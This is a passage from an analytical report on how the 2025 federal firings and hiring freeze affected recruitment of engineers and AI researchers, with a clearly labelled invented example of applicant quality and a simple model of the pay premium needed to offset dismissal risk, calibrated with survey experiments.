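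These measures helped, but a deferment only postpones the debt. Someone who graduated in May 2025 would have reached the original deadline in November 2026. A student whose job offer disappears may owe the government money for not having taken the job, a risk that fired engineers don't face because they keep the salary already paid.

The episode provides almost no evidence of unwillingness to serve, since these people had trained for federal work and sought it. It is much stronger evidence on whether the government keeps its promises. A student considering the scholarship now has to weigh the risk of still owing the debt if the job disappears. The program could remove that fear by cancelling the debt of anyone who applied in good faith and received no offer.

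Law graduates had a similar experience, although they faced no debt clause. Gray (2026), who directs an association for legal careers, reports that federal employment among the class of 2025 fell by 37 percent after agencies withdrew offers from their competitive honors programs months before graduation. The drop in employment does not by itself show that young lawyers had lost interest in government work.

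### The freeze, the job market and AI salaries

The hiring freeze distorts every measure that counts people who got jobs. Agencies hired nearly 23,000 people a month between April 2024 and January 2025, then 7,385 a month in February and March, according to OPM (2025). *Postings vs accessions*, a chart of USAJobs and personnel data, shows that postings collapsed almost immediately in most departments. Brookings found that agencies were still listing thousands of jobs, but that only a fraction of those listings resulted in a hiring decision.

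The freeze may also have changed how people felt about federal work. Someone who wrote four essays for a job that an agency never filled has a reason, unrelated to the dismissals, to skip the next advertisement. The freeze and the firings came in the same weeks, so their effects on later applicants are very hard to separate.

The weak job market for junior programmers gave them more reason to apply. Unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 reached 5.6 percent at the end of 2025, up from 4.2 percent in mid-2023 (Rogelberg 2026, *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year*). Stanford researchers found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI (NTD, *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say*). Technology companies advertised 9 percent fewer jobs on Handshake in 2025, and 70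 percent of computer science majors in the class of 2026 said they were pessimistic about their careers (Tarnowski 2026, *What 2025 taught us about the labor market*).

When technology hiring slowed in 2024, more students looked for government jobs. The 2025 slump should have led even more of them to do so, so a federal job that drew only its usual number of applicants that year would have drawn fewer than expected.

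Anxious students also send more applications each. In the survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, the class of 2025 submitted ten on average, up from six the year before. An employer could therefore receive two-thirds more applications from the same number of interested people. On Handshake, the class of 2026 submitted 23 applications per full-time job, up from 11 for the class of 2023. Tech Force's ten applications per place looks less impressive by comparison, although its technical test and longer application would have put off casual applicants.

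Federal recruiters seeking the most sought-after AI researchers had to compete with industry salaries that were already far above federal pay. Even new computer science graduates could expect starting salaries nearly 7 percent higher in 2026 than the year before, according to VnExpress' *Computer science ranks third most in-demand US bachelor’s degree*. The Commerce Department's AI testing center raised its advertised salary range by 1 percent. An experienced researcher who ignored the center's advertisement in 2026 may have been frightened by the firings or may have had a better offer than in 2024.

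### More applicants but fewer strong ones

The last two pressures affect different people, so total applications can rise while the best candidates stop applying. The following table uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose an agency gives every applicant a test that nine in ten strong candidates and one in ten others pass. After a round of firings, half of the strong candidates don't apply, while a bad job market increases the number of other applicants by half.

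| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Other applicants | 900 | 1,350 |
| **All applicants** | **1,000** | **1,400** |
| Strong applicants who pass | 90 | 45 |
| Others who pass | 90 | 135 |
| **All who pass** | **180** | **180** |

The agency receives 40 percent more applications and the same number of people pass its test as before, but the share of strong candidates among those who pass has fallen from half to a quarter. If it picks 60 of them at random, it will hire about 15 strong engineers instead of 30. The agency could truthfully report record interest, and its managers might not notice the decline until the new staff had been at work for some months.

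An agency could also lose its strongest applicants because companies had raised their offers, even if the firings had frightened nobody. To find out the reason, it would have to ask those people why they hadn't applied.

### Procedure or reputation

Kupor thinks that plenty of people want to work for the government but that its hiring process loses them. Hiring takes about 101 days on average from first interest to first day, against a target of 80, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026). OPM explains in *Trust, but Verify* that people had to apply and assess themselves separately for each job, so the government often lost candidates who would have suited another agency but never heard of the opening. Shared lists of tested candidates are meant to fix this.

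Hiring has been delayed. By the end of 2025, the Internal Revenue Service had brought in only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it wanted for the 2026 tax season, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* also blames slow, separate procedures and argues that OPM has not gone far enough. It recommends that agencies sharing a list of candidates hold interviews on the same days and make offers on the same short timetable.

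Critics put more weight on the administration's effect on the government's reputation as an employer. Stier told the Miami Herald that the administration had fired people arbitrarily and "demolished the morale" of those who stayed, and was "at best trying to recoup lost ground". Kupor conceded to the Washington Post that the government probably now needs to hire back some of the skills it lost, which he attributes to the ordinary difficulty of judging how far to restructure.

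The two sides are partly explaining different things. Federal hiring was slow long before 2025, which helps explain why so few applicants become employees, but a long-standing delay does not easily explain a sudden fall in applications. Veterans Affairs took 48 days to hire someone in the spring of 2026, less than half the average that Kupor complains about, and applications there were still falling as openings rose. The figures support the critics' view that the cuts put people off, at least for medical staff.

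The evidence favors OPM's position on early-career technologists. Enough young people applied that hundreds of approved candidates were left waiting for agencies to act, and the one survey that tracked people under 35 found no drop in interest after December 2025. Some young people probably applied because the job market was poor, so fewer may apply when companies start hiring juniors again.

Neither side has a direct count of how many experienced engineers and AI researchers applied. The doctors' refusals suggest that skilled people with good alternatives react strongly to insecurity, and the invented example shows how their absence could go unnoticed. OPM could reduce this uncertainty with little extra work. It already lets the public sort job announcements by occupation, grade and subagency, so it could add the number of applications for each announcement from the years before and after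 February 2025.

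## How much pay offsets the risk of losing the job

No agency has published figures showing whether experienced engineers and AI researchers are avoiding federal jobs. Another way to judge how much job insecurity matters is to estimate the extra pay, or risk premium, the government would have to offer them to accept it. A short calculation gives a first estimate, and experiments on job choice show how far people depart from it.

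### A simple model

Suppose two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra chance *d* of dismissal each year, and that dismissal costs the worker an amount *L*. Someone who takes the riskier job can expect to lose *d* × *L* a year on average, so an employer who adds that much to the salary makes the two jobs about equally attractive:

risk premium ≈ *d* × *L*

An engineer who earns $160,000 a year and would need six months to find a similar job would lose $80,000 if dismissed. If the yearly chance of dismissal rises from 2 to 15 percent, *d* is 0.13 and the premium is $10,400 a year, or 6.5 percent of pay. If dismissal costs a full year's pay, the premium doubles to 13 percent.

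The 15 percent is an assumption, but it is within the range of 2025 dismissals. Agencies fired 25,406 probationary employees that February, equal to roughly 7 percent of all federal staff with less than two years' service. DOGE dismissed between 15 and 25 percent of USDS. The table shows the premium on a $160,000 salary for three levels of risk, each compared with a job with a 2 percent risk.

| Yearly chance of dismissal | Dismissal costs 3 months' pay | Dismissal costs 6 months' pay | Dismissal costs 12 months' pay |
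|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| 15% | $5,200 | $10,400 | $20,800 |
| 25% | $9,200 | $18,400 | $36,800 |

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that people who lost a job in 2022 were out of work for about 40 weeks. To offset a 15 percent risk of a search that long, a job would have to pay $16,000, or 10 percent, more, before counting any unemployment benefits.

The 1 percent that the Commerce Department's AI testing center added to its salary range in early 2026 would offset only two extra percentage points of risk of losing the job, even for someone who could find work in six months. But Tech Force's lowest salary is $64,000 above the Digital Corps figure, a larger gap than any premium in the table. If recruits worried only about lost pay, Tech Force would be paying far more than it needed to, especially since a fellow dismissed late in a two-year term loses only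 the few remaining months of salary.

### What the model leaves out

Most people would rather lose $10,400 for certain than face a 13 percent chance of losing $80,000, but the formula gives them equal weight. Suppose an engineer has no savings and finds a given percentage cut in income equally painful at any salary. That engineer would want about 9 percent extra pay, instead of 6.5, to face the same risks if dismissal meant losing half a year's salary. Someone with a year's pay in the bank would want closer to 6.5 percent.

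Dismissal can also lower later pay, particularly when the stated reason is poor performance. If the next job paid $8,000 a year less for three years, *L* would rise to $104,000 and the premium to about 8.5 percent of pay. Judge Alsup's order to correct the personnel files might reduce this loss, but it came seven months after the firings, when many of the workers had been looking for jobs.

The two terms in the formula also tend to rise together. When the government dismisses thousands of people in a month, they compete with each other for the same vacancies, so each takes longer to find work than a single engineer dismissed by a company would.

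An agency can cancel a project without dismissing anyone, so the premium should include a separate term for unfinished work. If the work is worth *M* a year to the engineer on top of the salary, and the chance of cancellation rises by *c*, the premium becomes roughly *d* × *L* + *c* × *M*. Payroll records don't show *M*, but researchers can estimate it with experiments.

### Measured values

In *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, Wiswall and Zafar (2016) estimated how much pay offsets the risk of being fired. They surveyed undergraduates at New York University in May 2012 and analyzed 247 responses. The students imagined being 30 and choosing among three jobs that differed only in the features listed. Eight of the 16 scenarios varied the salary, the chance of being fired within a year, the bonus and the share of men in similar jobs. Students gave the percent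 chance that they would take each job, and the economists used these answers to estimate each student's trade-offs separately.

On average, students would give up 2.8 percent of annual pay to lower the chance of dismissal by one percentage point. The simple model predicts only 0.5 percent if dismissal costs six months' pay. To match the students' figure, dismissal would have to cost nearly three years' pay, so they were probably counting damage to their careers, or dread, as well as lost salary. At the students' rate, 13 points of risk would be worth about 36 percent of pay. That is a long extrapolation, because the scenarios used risks typical of ordinary American jobs and the thirteenth point may matter less than the first.

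The average also combines two very different estimates. Women would give up 4 percent of their pay to lower the risk of losing the job by one percentage point, while men would give up 0.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The men's estimate is close to the simple model's, but it comes from only 86 young men, about half of them studying business or economics, so it is weak evidence about male software engineers. Students from families with below-median incomes also cared more about security. An agency that offers less security may therefore change who applies as well as how many.

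The choices were hypothetical, but when Wiswall and Zafar contacted some of the students about four years later, those who had strongly preferred features such as flexible hours were more likely to have jobs that offered them.

*Mission of the company, prosocial attitudes and job preferences* (Non, Rohde and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey experiment with 1,498 master's students in science and engineering at the Netherlands' two largest technical universities, a group more like Tech Force's recruits. Each student ranked three hypothetical jobs in each of five rounds. The jobs paid between €1,800 and €2,200 a month after tax and varied at random in features including contract, workload, autonomy and mission.

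Students valued a permanent contract at about €254 a month (13 percent of the middle salary) more than the least secure job, a two-year contract with a 20 percent chance of becoming permanent. Raising that chance to 80 percent was worth €174 a month, about two-thirds as much. Fellows could therefore place a high value on Representative Walkinshaw's proposed route from Tech Force into permanent work, even if it didn't guarantee anyone a job.

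Students would give up about €220 a month to work for a company committed to social responsibility and sustainability instead of one focused on profit, nearly as much as they would for a permanent job. They would give up €400 a month for full control over their own work, but only €81 for a nonprofit employer, a category that included government. The public sector therefore could not count on its status alone to attract these engineers.

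The Dutch figures give a rough value for *M*. If an American engineer earning $160,000 also valued mission at 11 percent of pay, *M* would be $17,600 a year. A change of leadership that raised the chance of cancellation by 30 percentage points would then add about $5,300 to the premium, half of what the risk of dismissal added in the original example.

Non and colleagues received valid answers from only 10 to 15 percent of the students they approached. Risk-tolerant students cared less about a permanent contract. The experiment estimated how much pay would offset a contract that ends on a known date, but a recruit may find sudden dismissal worse because it allows no time to prepare.

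Experiments in other countries have produced higher values. Health workers in western China would forgo about 18 percent of salary for an established state post, according to *Job preferences and trade-offs in rural health workforce retention*, and those with school-aged children valued it more. In *What Aspects of Formality Do Workers Value?* (Mahmud, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2017), the average worker surveyed in Bangladesh would give up 44 percent of income for a permanent contract. The alternative was no contract at all, so the figure is weak evidence about American engineers. But the average worker would also give up 12 percent for 30 days' notice of termination alone, which suggests that workers value security partly for the warning it gives. Federal staff on Schedule Policy/Career lose their right to 30 days' notice.

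Some people may not want a permanent job. *Medical Brain Drain*, a paper on medical students' job choices, suggests that students can see a permanent contract as either security or a loss of flexibility. This is close to Kupor's view of young technologists, and it would explain why some of them need no extra pay to take a two-year job.

Employed Americans would give up less pay for job security than the students would. *Employees will pay for job security, new data shows* (Barth, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,020 workers for the job site Monster, in which 54 percent said they would accept lower pay for more security, but only 28 percent would take a cut of 5 percent or more. That 28 percent is close to the Congressional Budget Office estimate OPM relied on, in which a quarter of federal employees valued their removal protections at 5 percent of salary or more. People who think dismissal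 is unlikely will give up little pay for protection from it, however much they would lose if it happened, so neither figure measures what they would give up if they expected a purge.

Choice experiments may also measure more than the value of the feature being tested. Adrjan, Balgova and colleagues found in *Job Ads as Signals* that advertising one benefit changes what people believe about features the ad doesn't mention, and that higher pay can lead them to expect a more stressful job. Some of the €254 may therefore reflect a belief that employers who offer permanent contracts treat their staff well. A recruiter might want that broader figure anyway, because applicants have reason to suspect other problems at an agency known for firing people.

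These estimates imply a premium of about 6.5 percent to more than a third of pay for a technologist who expects a 15 percent risk of dismissal. The lower part of the range seems more likely for engineers who can find work quickly. The Dutch figure of 13 percent comes from the most comparable people, although it measures the premium for the end of a contract rather than for a firing.

### Elections and the people already in government

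The extra pay needed to offset the risk of losing a job depends on how much risk applicants expect, and before 2025 they had little reason to expect a change of president to put their jobs at much risk. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) analyzed the records of 3.5 million federal employees outside the Defense Department between 1988 and 2011. In a new president's first year, the share of career senior executives who left rose by 1.6 percentage points, or about 110 people. The share rose by 0.2 points among supervisors, and there was little effect on departures across the workforce as a whole.

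The executives most likely to leave worked in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. In some of these agencies, political factors raised senior turnover by an estimated 31 percent over three years. Bolton and colleagues attribute this to both policy disagreement and lost influence. New appointees may shut out the career executives who advised their predecessors, while an engineer several levels down had less influence to lose.

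These are departures of existing staff, so they don't show who decided against applying. But a careful applicant could have learned from them that people at an engineer's level usually kept working through earlier transitions. The firings of 2025 broke with that pattern. The government also now has fewer career senior executives than at any time in at least 25 years, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*.

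How far applicants should raise their estimate of the risk depends on whether they expect the 2025 cuts to be repeated. If every new administration fired 7 percent of recent recruits once in a four-year term, the added risk would average less than two percentage points a year. Under the simple model, that would be worth less than 1 percent of pay. A premium of 6.5 percent or more makes sense only for people who expect dismissals to be much more frequent, who are applying to an office exposed to cuts, or who would start just before a change of president.

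Staff who keep their jobs may still find them less rewarding. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycle in the civil service. Many officials stayed on under presidents they disagreed with. It then compared contracts overseen by the same procurement officers before and after a change of president. Delays and cost overruns were greater when the officer was politically at odds with the administration.

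In a 2021 version of the paper, Spenkuch and colleagues put the overruns at 8 percent above the average overrun and attribute the difference to lower morale. The finding is about procurement officers, who may react differently from software engineers on short tours, but it suggests that job security keeps people in their jobs without keeping them motivated. An applicant who expects to lose motivation may wait for a president they prefer, even if promised job security.

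Politics also shaped reactions to the 2025 changes. Fenizia and Makridis's *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (2026) uses Gallup surveys to compare federal employees with similar state and local government workers. Federal employees' job satisfaction fell by about 0.4 standard deviations in the spring of 2025 and was still well below its earlier trend a year later. The share looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points early in 2025, but the increase disappeared later that year.

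Democrats and independents reacted strongly and Republicans much less, although the same rules covered them all. Republicans may have expected agencies to spare them, or may have agreed with the changes. In either case, a measure of how insecure employees feel will partly reflect their politics. If applicants react similarly, some will need a larger pay premium than others to take the same job, and the pattern could reverse under a Democratic president.

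Fenizia and Makridis found no partisan difference in who left. Existing staff have pensions to protect and would need to find another job before leaving, whereas outsiders can avoid government by not applying. Applications could therefore respond more strongly to the same events than resignations did.

In Brazil, ordinary city employees often lose their jobs when a new party takes over city hall. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared municipalities where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with others where the ruling party narrowly held on. New mayors brought in managers and ordinary staff across several services. Where the party changed, test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, while local schools outside the mayor's control showed no such effect. A replication,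 *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results.

The study measures the effect of turnover on schools and does not cover teachers who never applied. But Brazil's new mayors had no trouble filling posts. In a companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, Akhtari and colleagues report that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party. People evidently take public jobs that may not outlast the mayor, just as DOGE's recruits took jobs with a fixed end date. This kind of recruitment can fill vacancies quickly but shut out able people who support the other party.

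Insecurity can also affect what recruits choose to learn. In a 2007 model, the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty asked why officials would acquire expertise that is useful only inside their agency. No other employer will pay for it, so officials benefit from acquiring it only if they expect to stay and have a say in decisions. Tenure and discretion together give officials who care about policy a reason to learn, while those who don't care do the minimum.

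A high risk of dismissal gives technologists reason to concentrate on skills they can use elsewhere, such as a common programming language, rather than learn an old benefits system. An engineer who plans to stay ten years can expect to serve about nine of them if the yearly risk of dismissal is 2 percent, but only about five if it is 15 percent. A two-year term also limits the time recruits have to use what they learn, even if nobody is fired, so Tech Force may recruit good programmers and still leave agencies short of people who understand their systems.

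### Industry jobs are insecure too

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss an engineer without giving a reason, and software companies still fill their vacancies. OPM made a similar point when it defended Schedule Policy/Career. If technologists accept these terms at a company, it is hard to see why the same terms should deter them from a federal job.

Two at-will jobs can carry very different risks because employers differ in how often they fire people and whom they fire. The extra pay workers want for that risk may depend on these differences rather than on the employer's legal right to fire them. An engineer may also feel able to judge a company's finances but not the outcome of the next election.

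*Job Security as an Endogenous Job Characteristic* sets out the theory that workers who value security accept lower wages to get it, while those who care less about it take riskier jobs that pay more. By this account, an engineer at a software company already receives extra pay for the risk. A government job that is just as risky but pays less offers that engineer nothing in return for the lower salary, unless the work itself makes up the difference.

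Suppose a company offers $180,000 with a 10 percent yearly risk of dismissal, and an agency offers $160,000 with a 2 percent risk. If dismissal costs an engineer $80,000, the agency's greater security is worth $6,400 a year. An engineer who values the public mission at $15,000 will take the federal job, because the two advantages together exceed the $20,000 pay gap. If the federal risk then rises to 10 percent, the security advantage disappears and the same engineer will choose the company, even though the federal job is no riskier than the company's.

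Both critics of federal pay and promoters of federal service have counted job security as a benefit of government work. The conservative Heritage Foundation complained in *Improving Recruitment and Retention* that most comparisons understate federal compensation by leaving out benefits such as job security. By the same reasoning, losing that security reduces compensation even if salaries stay the same. The Partnership for Public Service lists job stability among the benefits of federal work in *Young people want to make a difference*, and research reviewed by The People Lab (2026) finds that people commonly associate public employees with "high job security".

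Job security probably never made up for most of the pay gap, though. In 2022, federal workers lost less time to job loss than similar private-sector workers did. The difference was 0.7 percent of the year, which is worth about $1,100 on a $160,000 salary. In 2010 it was 3.3 percent, or about $5,300. Even at the much higher value the New York students put on security, the 2022 advantage would have been worth only about 2.5 percent of pay. Federal workers with master's degrees earned 17 percent less than their counterparts, so most of them must have accepted lower pay for another reason, such as the benefits, the work itself or the lack of a better offer.

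Federal staff with doctorates had no measurable advantage in job security in 2022, so the objection that industry jobs are at-will is fairly persuasive for AI researchers with that degree. It is also persuasive for the engineers who joined USDS from Amazon and Google for a year or two. But it does not reduce the loss for a security specialist with a family who took a career post partly because it was hard to lose.

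People also sort themselves between government and private jobs by how much they value security. Mahmud and colleagues found that government workers in Bangladesh were more likely than private-sector employees to place a high value on long contracts. If American technologists sort themselves the same way, the government's traditional applicants would mind insecurity most. To replace them with people who already accept insecurity, the government would have to compete on pay with the companies that employ those people.

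Instead of raising salaries, an agency could guarantee severance, for example six months' pay for anyone it dismissed without proving poor work or misconduct. If applicants feared a 15 percent risk but the agency dismissed only 2 percent of them a year, severance would cost about $1,600 per recruit, against $10,400 for a salary premium paid to everyone. A later administration that wanted to fire recruits in bulk would face a large bill. Applicants would still have to believe that it would pay, and they might want a lawyer to review the contract, given that scholarship students' job offers disappeared in 2025.
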